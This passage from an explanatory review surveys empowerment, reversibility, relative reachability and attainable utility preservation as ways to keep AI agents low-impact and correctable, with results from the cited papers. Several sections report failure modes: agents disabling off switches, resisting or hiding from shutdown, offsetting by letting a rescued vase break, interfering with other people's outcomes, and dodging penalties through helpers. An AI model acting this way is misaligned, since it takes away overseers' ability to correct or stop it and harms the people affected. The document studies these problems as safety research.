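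5. The program measures how well the later state matches the current one with the person's action included, and subtracts the match without it. Apart from a constant, the difference estimates log [P(later state | state, both actions) / P(later state | state, assistant's action)].
6. The assistant receives this difference as its reward, learns from it by reinforcement learning, and the cycle begins again.

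Suppose a person pushes a door and is later in the next room. If the push raised the probability of being there from 40% to 80%, the ratio is 2, and the assistant's reward is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, or 1 bit. If the door was locked and the push made no difference, the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero. The average of these logarithms is the mutual information between the person's actions and later states, so an assistant can increase its reward by unlocking doors. The paper also proves a link between effective empowerment and the person's reward, under strong assumptions.

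On the grid with movable blocks, ESR did about as well as Du and colleagues' method (AvE) when there were two blocks, although it learned more slowly. With more blocks it did much better, while AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The harder test was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The part of the person was played by a program that had learned to imitate human players. These are the average scores:

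| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR beat random play by 21% to 40%, so it learned something useful. But the results are weak evidence on whether empowerment is better than inferring goals, because reward inference did no better than random play in two kitchens and much worse in Cramped Room.

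In Coordination Ring, the ESR assistant waited for the simulated person to put an onion in a pot, then added one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full. It had learned to build on what the person was doing. This helps if the person has chosen well, but a cook who knew the aim of the game might have filled the other pot. The method also has to observe the person's actions and learn by trial and error alongside them. The experiments included no human participants.

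### Writing the predictable code

The assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* writes the next few words of a program only when they are obvious, because typing them gives a programmer little influence over the result.

The method, Empower, trains an assistant on examples of where to stop. It cuts a finished program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. Empower keeps the longest stretch of the original program after the cut whose total probability stays above 2^−η, where η is a number the researchers choose. With η = 0.32, the threshold is about 80%. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 95%, 95%, 90% and 30%, the first three have a combined probability of 81%, and the fourth reduces it to 24%. The assistant therefore learns to suggest three tokens and stop.

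Empower's method is only loosely related to effective empowerment. The entropy of a programmer's next token limits how much information that token can carry about the rest of the program, and Empower estimates this entropy from the one token that appears in the example. But a token can be hard to predict without being important. A variable's name may be as uncertain as the choice of algorithm, and Empower would stop at both.

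The researchers first tested the assistants with another language model acting as the programmer, which could accept or reject each suggestion and then add its own code. With Gemma 3 27B as the programmer, an assistant based on the small model Llama 3.1 8B helped solve 17.6% of 554 competition problems after Empower training. The best of the alternatives, which included untrained assistants and assistants trained on suggestions of fixed length, reached 7.0%. With Llama 3.3 70B as the programmer, the figures were 28.2% and 17.0%. The gain was smaller when Qwen3 8B was the assistant and Llama 3.3 70B the programmer, at 21.8% compared with 19.8%, a difference about the size of the standard error. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version omits the original's headline claim of a 192% improvement in simulation but keeps the results from human participants.

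Those results come from 18 people who each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant had Empower training, and the other was the same model without it, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which. Afterward, 78% of participants said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more, and 61% found its suggestions more relevant, though the 61% result could easily be chance. Participants accepted 8.1% of the Empower assistant's suggestions, against 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from it.

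The Empower assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were roughly half as long. People may have liked it because it stopped at the right places or because it interrupted them less. In the simulations, Empower also beat assistants limited to ten tokens, which suggests that shorter suggestions alone do not explain its advantage, but the study with people did not test this separately. That study measured what participants preferred and kept, not whether they solved more problems.

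Empower relies heavily on knowledge of what programmers usually want, though it does not estimate what an individual programmer wants. A language model can identify predictable code because it has learned from a great deal of code that people wrote for their own purposes. During training, the model that judges likelihood is given only the code so far, not the problem the programmer is solving. It can still recognise a half-written sorting function and predict the rest, because people who start one generally want to finish it. The assistant's instructions even include the sentence "Please try to infer what the human wants".

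The ICML version describes the training text as what the model "is confident every human would write". That description fits the simulations better than the study with people, which used η = 4 and so a threshold of only 6.25% for the whole suggestion. A ten-token suggestion would pass if each token had a probability of 76%. Such a suggestion involves much guessing about what the programmer wants, so the programmer's ability to reject it matters more.

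### Control that serves no goal

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) tests what empowerment rewards when some of a person's options are useless. In its hypothetical case, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. A robot can either let the person reach any of the goals or block them all and offer a board of seven switches that do nothing except flip.

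With the board, the person can flip one of seven switches or none at each of three steps, which allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits. With real help, the person can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or reach none, which allows 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the board, even though the person then cannot reach any goal. The board still scores higher, by 6 bits to 2.3, if only final states are counted, as in the original definition.

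One could leave the switches out of the description of the world, but someone would first have to decide that they don't matter to the person. Effective empowerment avoids this mistake, because someone pursuing one of the four goals has no reason to touch the board, but it fails when the robot swaps the controls for two goals. Suppose each control worked 90% of the time before the swap, and the person keeps using them the same way. Their actions carry 0.9 bits of information about what happens both before and after the swap, but after it they never get what they want. An assistant that maximised effective empowerment would have no reason to swap the controls back.

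Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments with neither of these problems. Every outcome was a possible goal, and the simulated person always took the action most likely to achieve theirs. Across the 50 states in each environment, empowerment had an average rank correlation of 0.58 with a score based on how likely the person was to achieve each goal, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They also measured how much an observer could learn about the person's goal from what happened. The state with the most empowerment was also best by that measure in 58% of environments. In further simulations, the two rankings agreed less as the number of actions and outcomes grew.

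## Reversibility and reachability

For an assistant that only has to protect options, not add to them, the simplest rule is never to do anything it can't undo.

### When an action is reversible

An action in state s is *reversible* if, whatever state it leads to, some policy brings the world back to s. Opening a drawer is reversible and breaking a vase is not. Many actions fall in between, because the way back is uncertain or expensive. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, set out these grades:

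- An action is *weakly reversible* if, after every possible outcome, at least one course of events leads back to s.
- It is *strongly reversible* if some policy is sure to get back eventually, provided that repeating an action sooner or later produces each of its possible results.
- It is *reversible within budget k* if getting back costs at most k. The weak version uses the cheapest successful way back from each outcome, and the strong version uses the most expensive course of events that the policy could lead to.

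Their example is a program that shops online for someone. Every action costs 1, except that returning an item costs 10. Adding an item to the cart never costs more than 1 to undo. If the program places an order that has not yet shipped, it can cancel, search for the item again and put it back in the cart, for a total of 3. Once the order has shipped, getting the item back in the cart costs at least 12. But the item may become unavailable each time the program tries to add it again, and the program must then repeat the search. It will succeed eventually, but no fixed budget is sure to cover all the attempts.

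Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an assistant built on a language model could go ahead when the cost of undoing an action is guaranteed to stay below a small limit, and otherwise ask a person. It might have to ask often. In a set of standard planning problems with 1,871 actions, their method found a possible way back for 900, but a guaranteed limit on its cost for only 383. It proved 158 irreversible and left 813 unsettled. The rule also depends on the costs assigned to actions, which can differ between users. Returning a parcel may be trivial for one user and very hard for another who cannot leave the house.

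These definitions use no probabilities, so an action counts as weakly reversible even if the way back almost never works. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, combine probability and time in one number. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps from x to y, E is the average over what might happen, and the maximum is over all policies. If the agent never gets there, γᴺ counts as 0. With γ = 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81. If repairing a broken vase takes ten steps and works half the time, with no second try, the intact vase has a reachability of about 0.17. With γ = 1, time makes no difference, and R is the highest possible probability of ever getting there, here 0.5.

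### Counting what becomes harder to reach

A strict ban on irreversible actions would stop an agent from making an omelette, since that requires breaking eggs. Krakovna and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty, β × d, from the agent's reward at each step, where d measures how far the current state departs from the baseline and β sets the penalty's weight.

The simplest choice for d is 1 − R(current state; baseline), which is high when the baseline is hard to get back to. It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent makes the baseline unreachable. After breaking the eggs, the cook would face no further penalty for setting the kitchen on fire. *Relative reachability* avoids this by looking at every state the world could be in:

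d = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current state; s), 0),

where |S| is the number of states. For each state s, the formula takes the amount by which s has become harder to reach than it would be from the baseline. It ignores states that have become easier to reach, and averages the losses. Suppose there are ten states, all reachable from the baseline. If pushing a box against a wall leaves seven within reach and pushing it into a corner leaves four, the penalties with γ = 1 are 0.3 and 0.6.

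Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can't move it again, and a slightly longer route leaves the box movable. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting position, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Agents with no penalty or the simplest penalty pushed the box into the corner, while agents with a relative reachability penalty took the longer route.

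Comparing states one by one also detects losses that empowerment can miss. If an agent destroys a vase but saves a dish of sushi that someone was about to eat, the agent may have as many options as before. Relative reachability counts every state with an intact vase as lost, and saving the sushi does not offset that loss.

The formula becomes less sensitive to damage as damage accumulates. Suppose an agent can break any of ten vases, and every combination of broken and intact vases counts as a state. With γ = 1, breaking the first vase puts half of these states out of reach, and breaking the second removes another quarter. Breaking the tenth removes less than a thousandth, so an agent that has broken nine has almost no reason to spare the last.

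The formula also does not separate intended effects from side effects. That depends on β, the weight on the penalty, which has to be low enough that the agent will break eggs to make an omelette and high enough that it won't damage the rest of the kitchen. In the experiments, the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best by the designer's true preferences, which the agent could not observe. The choice of β therefore relied on knowledge of what people want.

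### Three baselines and their errors

The agent also needs a baseline. The *starting state* is the world as the agent found it. The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

The table shows what an agent with a discounted relative reachability penalty has reason to do in three cases. The sushi and vase cases come from the 2018 experiments. The door case is a worked example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020).

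| Baseline | Sushi on its way to a diner | Vase about to fall off a belt | Front door opened to go out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi away | Saves the vase | Closes the door |
| Inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase, then puts it back | Closes the door |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase | Leaves the door open |

In the sushi case, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry diner. Once the diner eats it, no state containing that dish is reachable. An agent that compares the world with its starting state can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt, which is called *interference*. The inaction baseline removes this incentive because the diner would have eaten the sushi anyway.

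In the vase case, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. In the baseline, where the agent does nothing, the vase breaks. States with a broken vase are therefore slightly harder to reach after the rescue than from the baseline, since someone would first have to break the vase. With discounting, this produces a small penalty at every step. The agent already has its reward, so it avoids further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break, which is called *offsetting*. The stepwise baseline prevents this because, once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe.

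The stepwise baseline by itself misses delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step. The usual remedy is to predict what would happen if the agent acted and then did nothing, and compare this with what would happen if it had not acted.

Even this fails in the door case, where an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will then knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. From then on, the open door and the broken vase are the default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020)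 gives a more serious case, in which a car that has accelerated will run a red light and hit a pedestrian unless it brakes. The agent receives the penalty for this when it accelerates, and then has no reason to brake.

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo one of the agent's earlier actions. The agent opened the door only to go shopping, but keeping the vase intact was the point of its task. An agent can't use reachability alone to distinguish these cases.

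Inaction can also be a poor baseline. On a winding road, a driver who does nothing crashes, so an agent at the wheel would face no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. And because relative reachability ignores gains in reachability, it gives an agent no reason to let people switch it off. In another test with the inaction baseline, the agent disabled its off switch.

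### Keeping future tasks possible

In the 2020 paper, side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same place. Breaking a vase, for example, is a loss because someone may want to put flowers in it. The agent therefore gets a bonus for being able to complete possible future tasks. Each task is to reach some state g, and the bonus is γᴺ averaged over all states g, where N is the number of steps the agent would need to reach g.

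On its own, this bonus would reward interference again, because no future task can involve the sushi once the diner has eaten it. Krakovna and colleagues solve this with an imaginary second agent that starts from the inaction baseline. Both agents pursue the same goal, and the real agent gets the bonus only when both have reached it. If they need n and n′ steps, the bonus is γ raised to the larger of n and n′. With γ = 0.9, a real agent 3 steps from the goal gets 0.59 if the imaginary agent is 5 steps away, the same as if both were 5 steps away. The imaginary agent can never complete a task that needs the sushi, because the diner eats it in the baseline, so taking the dish off the belt adds no bonus.

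The paper proves that, in a world without chance, an agent with this bonus and no task can do no better than follow the baseline. The method creates the same incentives there as relative reachability with the inaction baseline. Chance makes it harder to compare outcomes with the baseline. Suppose that one time in ten, a person will walk in and knock over a vase. The agent should let this happen when it would, and otherwise leave the vase intact, so it has to know whether the person will come. A simulator can replay the same random events without the agent, but nobody can do that in the real world.

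In grid worlds small enough for exact calculation, the method avoided both interference and side effects. When a neural network estimated the bonus, the agent interfered 0.64 times per episode in the sushi world without the imaginary agent and 0.05 times with it. It still caused 1.04 side effects per episode in the hardest world, compared with 3 for an agent with no bonus.

The method lets an agent close the door behind it, but could also let it put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues would prevent this with a task reward for every moment the vase is intact. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) raise three objections in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. The reward may be large enough to make the agent accept other harms that come with the finished state. Many tasks have no finished state. And an agent that keeps earning reward has a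 reason to stop people from shutting it down.

It can also be hard to say which results belong to the task. In an interview with Krakovna on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety, the host Daniel Filan described an agent that finds a cure for cancer. The people it saves go on to do things they would not otherwise have done, and no designer could list them all in the reward. Krakovna had no good answer, and thought the agent might need information about human preferences.

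The bonus also treats every state as an equally likely goal, much as Pattanaik and Xu's ranking treats every option alike. An agent with a better idea of what people will ask for next can be more useful. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) describes a robot whose current task is to put block A in a red area. A planner that considers only this task moves a white block to the blue area, and has to move it again when the next task is to put block B there. A planner that estimates the effort future tasks will take moves the white block straight to a white area, which takes a little more effort at first.

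### Irreversible but wanted

Nobody can uncook a meal or put a removed appendix back as it was. Someone who promises to sell a house has to sign it over for good to keep that promise, and the buyer would not want an assistant to keep the sale reversible.

Describing the state in more detail doesn't help, because it only adds to the list of things lost. A suitable baseline sometimes helps. A patient who would die without surgery loses far more under the inaction baseline than from the operation. But the stepwise baseline would be a poor comparison halfway through the operation, because doing nothing at that point leaves the patient open on the table. For a meal, or an operation that improves someone's life without saving it, the agent has to know that the result is worth the loss.

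### Reversible but harmful

Suppose an assistant forwards a private medical letter to its user's employer. It can delete the copy and restore every file, but the employer still knows what the letter said. If the state includes only files and objects, the action counts as completely reversible. Adding what each person knows to the state corrects this, because the assistant can't make the employer forget.

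However, telling the employer the time of a meeting then becomes irreversible too. If the state records each fact separately as known or unknown, either disclosure makes half the states unreachable, so the formula gives both the same penalty. To treat them differently, the assistant has to know what the user wants to keep private, and from whom.

Pain is harder to include in a measure of reversibility, because someone who recovers completely from a day of pain may have a body just as it was before. Adding their memories to the state would register most such days, but a day of pain is bad even if the person later forgets it. The state would have to record the past itself, for example as a running total of hours in pain. That total can never fall, so the pain would count as irreversible, but so would reading if the state kept a total of hours spent reading. If the state included the whole past,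 the world could never return to an earlier state and every action would be irreversible. A designer who singles out pain already knows that people want to avoid it, and could more simply penalise it directly.

### How fine the description should be

Measuring change in physical detail causes similar trouble. *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* points out that just running a computer gives off heat, which alters later weather, and that using it changes when people do things, whom they meet and which children they have. At that level of detail, anything an agent does has enormous effects. Tracking only large objects doesn't solve the problem. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe an AI system that finds it has slightly disturbed the Earth's motion, which will shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Measured by mass displaced, killing everyone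 on Earth would be trivial by comparison.

Lindner and colleagues give a more ordinary example, a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The controller may release a little poison rather than a larger amount of oxygen. Changing the size of the penalty doesn't fix this, because it is still the same per kilogram for both.

In the AXRP interview, Krakovna said that a measure of side effects that is both useful and independent of human values is "probably not possible". One example discussed was Stuart Armstrong's robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. If the water is ordinary, anyone can refill the bucket, but if it is special to someone, the loss may be permanent. Krakovna suggested using human preferences to choose how the agent describes the world, or to give some states more weight than others. Such a separate penalty might be easier for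 people to inspect than a single reward that covers everything, but Krakovna was not certain that learning the preferences it needs would be easier than learning human values in general.

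## Attainable utility preservation

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) replaces the states in relative reachability with goals, and penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue them. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed it in *Conservative Agency* for designers who expect to get the reward function wrong at first. If they send a factory robot to the wrong place, they can correct the mistake afterwards, unless the robot has wrecked expensive equipment on the way. The aim was to keep the robot able to do whatever its designers eventually ask for, without knowing what that will be.

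### How the penalty works

The designer supplies a task reward R and a set of *auxiliary rewards*, R₁ to R_N. The set doesn't have to include what the designer really wants. In the first experiments the auxiliary rewards were random, which means that each one gave every state an arbitrary number between 0 and 1. The agent's reward for taking action a in state s then comes from five steps:

1. For each auxiliary reward Rᵢ, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the discounted total it could collect by taking action a and then pursuing Rᵢ as well as possible.
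2. It finds the same value for doing nothing, written Qᵢ(s, ∅).
3. It takes the difference between the two, ignoring the sign, and adds up these differences over all the auxiliary rewards.
4. It divides the sum by the total value of doing nothing, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter.
5. It multiplies the result by a weight λ and subtracts it from the task reward.

In one line, this is

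R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Suppose a robot has two auxiliary goals, worth 10 and 6 if it does nothing. Pushing a crate aside would make both worth 7. The changes are 3 and 1, which add up to 4. Dividing by 16, the total value if the robot does nothing, gives a penalty of 0.25. If the push earns a task reward of 1 and the penalty's weight, λ, is 0.67, the robot receives about 0.83. The robot never pursues the auxiliary goals and uses them only to measure what it could still do.

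As Naiff and Goel point out, relative reachability has the same general form. It has one auxiliary goal for each state, which is to reach that state, and it counts only losses.

### Why gains count too

The penalty counts gains as well as losses, so it grew in the example when the second goal became easier, even though a more capable robot doesn't obviously harm anyone. Counting gains matters when people are about to switch the robot off. Once off, it can't achieve any of its auxiliary goals, so hiding in the factory would raise the value of all of them compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage hiding, but a penalty on all changes gives the robot a reason to accept being switched off. It also gives the robot a reason not to switch itself off, since that would be a loss.

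An impact penalty that doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones also discourages good changes. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a system that discovers a free way to capture carbon dioxide while doing its job. People would want it to go ahead, but the penalty discourages it.

The formula also needs a correction for delayed effects. Suppose a robot will shut down in two steps unless it disables its off switch, and a single auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step it stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because Q is calculated as if the robot will pursue the auxiliary goal from the next step on, and so will disable the switch then. The difference is only 1, even though a robot that kept doing nothing would shut down.

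Turner and colleagues handle delayed effects in the usual way, by comparing two simulations. One begins with the action and the other without it, followed by several steps of inaction in both. If the action disables the off switch, the robot is still on at the end of the first simulation but off at the end of the second, so the action receives a large penalty.

### Five small tests

Turner and colleagues tried AUP in five grid worlds, each testing whether an agent makes one kind of mistake. The agent could move in four directions or stay still, for up to 20 steps. It earned 1 for completing its task. If it caused the side effect, the researchers took 2 off its score, but the agent never observed this deduction.

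- **Crate:** The direct route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where it stays for good.
- **Pedestrian:** A person paces across the route, and the agent should not bump into them.
- **Off switch:** The episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables its off switch. It can't reach the goal in that time, so the best result is to leave the task unfinished.
- **Vase:** The agent should take a vase off a conveyor belt and not put it back.
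- **Pallet:** A pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should not block it.

The table shows which agents achieved the best result in each world. "Full AUP" uses simulation and the stepwise inaction baseline.

| Agent | Crate | Pedestrian | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
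| AUP without simulation | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Relative reachability and the losses-only version of AUP failed the off-switch test because they ignore gains. AUP without simulation failed because of the delay problem. The version with the starting-state baseline had a similar fault, since the auxiliary values at the start already reflected the agent's ability to disable the switch, so disabling it changed little. The other failures were offsetting, where the agent with the inaction baseline put the vase back on the belt, and interference, where the agent with the starting-state baseline blocked the pallet.

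Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised gains. The table is therefore better evidence for those two choices than for measuring goals instead of states. Measuring goals has the advantage that the agent may need only a few of them. Relative reachability compares every pair of states, whereas five random auxiliary rewards were enough to protect the crate.

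In these worlds, λ also had an upper limit. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary value to 0. The fraction in the formula was then 1, so the agent's reward was 1 − λ. With λ above 1, that reward was negative, and the agent never finished its task.

The pedestrian test is less reassuring than it sounds, because the agent avoided the person for the same reason that it avoided wedging the crate. Contact removed the person from the grid, so the agent could no longer reach any state that contained the person. The penalty included nothing about injury or what the person wanted.

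*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) reports a later test in which agents were given a new goal after ten steps and scored on that goal over the whole run. In the crate world, the AUP agent did better than an agent with no penalty on 78% of 1,000 random goals. In the pedestrian world, it did better on only 49%, with a median difference close to zero. In both worlds, it did far better when the new goal was to finish the task without the side effect, and only slightly worse when the new goal was the exact opposite. Turner called the large advantage unsurprising because the method was built to pass those tests. The AUP agent had therefore kept some ability to pursue a different goal, but in the pedestrian world this did not make it better at a typical random goal.

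### A larger game

Small grid worlds have a few dozen states, so an agent can learn the value of each one. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many living neighbours it has. The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy cells. It earns reward for building grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. Green patterns also grow on the grid, and the agent can easily wreck them without affecting its task reward. The paper measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with those that would have been there without the agent.

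A separate random number for every state would be impossible to learn in a world this large. Instead, the agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while the program collected images of the game. A neural network learned to compress each image into a single number from which it could roughly rebuild the picture, and that number became the only auxiliary reward. Nobody chose it for its meaning or designed it to protect green cells. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could pursue this reward, and then trained on its task with the AUP penalty.

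The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, few green patterns | Higher | 28% as many |
| Build grey cells, more green patterns | Lower | 63% as many |
| Build grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 11% higher | 39% as many |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% as many |

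Surprisingly, a penalty could raise the task reward. Turner and colleagues suspected that the penalty happened to guide learning, since the AUP agent also learned faster once the penalty began. An agent that had already learned its task perfectly could not gain in this way.

They also tested a cruder penalty, which applied to any difference between the current grid and the starting one. In two of the three tasks without random yellow cells, it prevented more side effects than AUP, though the agent earned less reward. Where yellow cells kept appearing, the grid changed whatever the agent did, and the agent with the crude penalty wandered and usually earned no reward. AUP's main advantage was therefore that it let the agent keep doing its task, especially when the grid was changing on its own.

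In the small worlds, adding auxiliary rewards had reduced side effects, but in SafeLife, agents with four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than agents with one. Turner and colleagues did not know why. The kind of random reward mattered too. When they replaced the compressed image with a random weighting of the pixels, AUP cut side effects by 48% in the task with random yellow cells but only slightly in the others. Raising the final value of λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

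The main comparison tested agents in the same environments they had trained in. Side effects tended to rise when the researchers increased the number of training environments, although the AUP agent still caused fewer than the agent with no penalty. AUP affects only what an agent eventually learns to do, so the agent can still cause serious damage while learning.

### Whose abilities the penalty protects

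AUP protects a person only where the person's abilities increase and decrease with the agent's. The same limit applies to the robot that can always unlock a door it has locked.

A household robot has to clear a table where a woman who uses a wheelchair keeps her medicine. It can put the medicine in a low drawer or on a high shelf, and from either place it could return the medicine to the table in two steps. If the auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the medicine is on the table, and the discount factor is 0.99, then leaving it there is worth 100 and a two-step delay reduces that by about 2. AUP therefore gives the drawer and the shelf the same small penalty, even though the woman can't reach the shelf.

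A better auxiliary goal doesn't solve this. Suppose the designer adds a reward for her having the medicine in her hand. The robot could still take it down from the shelf and give it to her, so this goal also remains easy to achieve. Each Q-value measures how well the robot would do if it went on to pursue the auxiliary goal. But the robot's actual task is to clear the table, and it has no reason to fetch the medicine.

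The penalty can also discourage the robot from helping. If the robot gives her the only key to a cupboard, it becomes less able to pursue any goal that involves the cupboard's contents. AUP penalises this loss, and her new ability to open the cupboard herself does not reduce the penalty.

In 2021, the host of AXRP raised the general objection with Turner, asking why we should measure the robot's loss when it breaks a vase, since the loss that matters is the owner's. Turner replied that the reason was largely practical, because designers know which actions a robot can take, but it is hard to list everything a person can do. Turner also argued that the robot's abilities can limit the person's losses. If people can still correct the robot, and it can still do the right thing, they can get back much of what they wanted by giving it the right goal. Turner added that this assumes the robot's ability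 to achieve a goal reflects the goal's value to the person, which isn't always true. For example, a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner.

This reply works if the woman can tell the robot to bring the medicine down. It fails if the robot is away charging when she needs the medicine, or if the robot works for someone else and ignores her. AUP preserves the chance to correct the agent later, but a bystander may never get that chance. The penalty covers only the agent's own abilities, so an agent may also avoid it by building a helper.

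### What the designer still has to choose

With AUP, the designer doesn't have to list every possible side effect, but must still choose a baseline, a set of auxiliary goals and a value for λ. Lindner and colleagues argue that none of these is a neutral technical choice.

Using inaction as the baseline requires someone to know that doing nothing is safe, which it isn't for an agent driving a car. An engineer could instead program a safe default, such as staying in lane and slowing down, but this takes knowledge of driving and of what counts as safe. Simulation has a related flaw because it assumes that the agent will do nothing after its next action. A robot considering a jump therefore has to evaluate it as if it could not prepare to land.

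On AXRP, Turner agreed that some environments have no suitable way to do nothing. Turner thought a good default would keep the agent able to pursue whatever goal people give it later. Turner expected AUP and similar methods to have a lot of trouble when an agent has to make quick, irreversible choices that depend on the true goal. Turner also suggested a default policy that makes the agent as able as possible to achieve many goals. This would keep the crate out of the corner, but in the real world it would mean gathering resources. It would also lead the agent to interfere with sushi on a conveyor belt.

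Turner had no solution to the case in which the agent leaves the front door open. The stepwise baseline was partly meant to count people's reactions. If an action would lead people to correct the agent or switch it off, the prediction includes their response, and the penalty reflects it. But the calculation doesn't distinguish a person who objects from the wind that blows through the door.

A designer can use the auxiliary goals to include what people value. For a chemical plant's controller, the designer could choose goals that depend on clean air and leave out goals that depend on harmless gases, so that the controller would be penalised only for the pollution that matters. Lindner and colleagues accept that AUP allows this, but point out that the designer would then have to specify those values well across every situation, which is the difficulty AUP was supposed to reduce. Turner and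 colleagues expected a few relevant goals to work well in environments that the agent can only partly observe. They imagined training a robot to handle vases, clean and make widgets, then using what it had learned to penalise damage during a more ambitious task. This would take much less work than listing every side effect, but someone would still have chosen those goals because people care about them.

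The weight λ determines how much change is acceptable for a given amount of task reward. Turner and colleagues suggested that designers could start with a high value, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the range of good values may be very narrow. If λ falls in fixed steps, one step may take the agent from doing nothing to doing serious harm. Turner also said on AXRP that even if designers could set the permitted impact exactly, rival companies would be under pressure to allow a little more.

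Turner's thesis derives a value for λ in an idealised case where a person reveals the true goal at a random time, with the same probability p at every step. Until then, the agent should balance pursuing its best guess at the goal against preserving its ability to pursue whatever the person reveals. The correct weight on that ability is p/(1 − p), the odds of learning the goal at any given step, so if p is 0.1, the weight is 1/9. Turner concludes that the weight should increase when people expect to correct the agent later, but the formula gives the opposite result, because later correction means a smaller p, and at p = 0.01 the weight falls to 1/99.

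The derivation still requires knowing what people might want. It needs a probability for each goal the person might reveal, much like Kreps's list of possible tastes, and Turner acknowledges that these probabilities are hard to specify. It also treats gains in the agent's ability as benefits, because it assumes that the person will always be able to reveal the goal. AUP penalises gains because an agent might prevent the person from revealing it. The thesis does not derive AUP's combination of baseline and absolute changes, and describes those choices as "more of an art than a science".

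More recent work keeps AUP's penalty but also gives people a say in what the agent does. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) extends AUP to agents that can't observe the whole state, by comparing what they expect to happen given their beliefs. The penalty ranks fourth of five objectives, below deferring to people, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth, and above doing the task. The objectives are weighted so that the higher one takes priority in any conflict. Nayebi proves that in the one-round version, the best policy is always to wait for a person's decision before acting. That person can then stop a harmful action that the penalty misses, provided they understand what the agent is about to do.

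*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary values with scores from a group of reviewers, which may be other AI models. Its method raises λ after bad outcomes and lowers it after acceptable ones. This spares the designer from guessing λ in advance, but only if someone can identify a safe default and tell the system which outcomes were bad.

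## Information gain

An assistant that widens or protects options never has to find out what the person wants. It could instead try to learn more before it acts, and *information gain* measures how much it can expect to learn. Let θ be something the assistant does not know, and H(θ) its entropy, the measure of uncertainty that also appears in the formula for empowerment. The information gain of action a is

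IG(a) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | o, a)],

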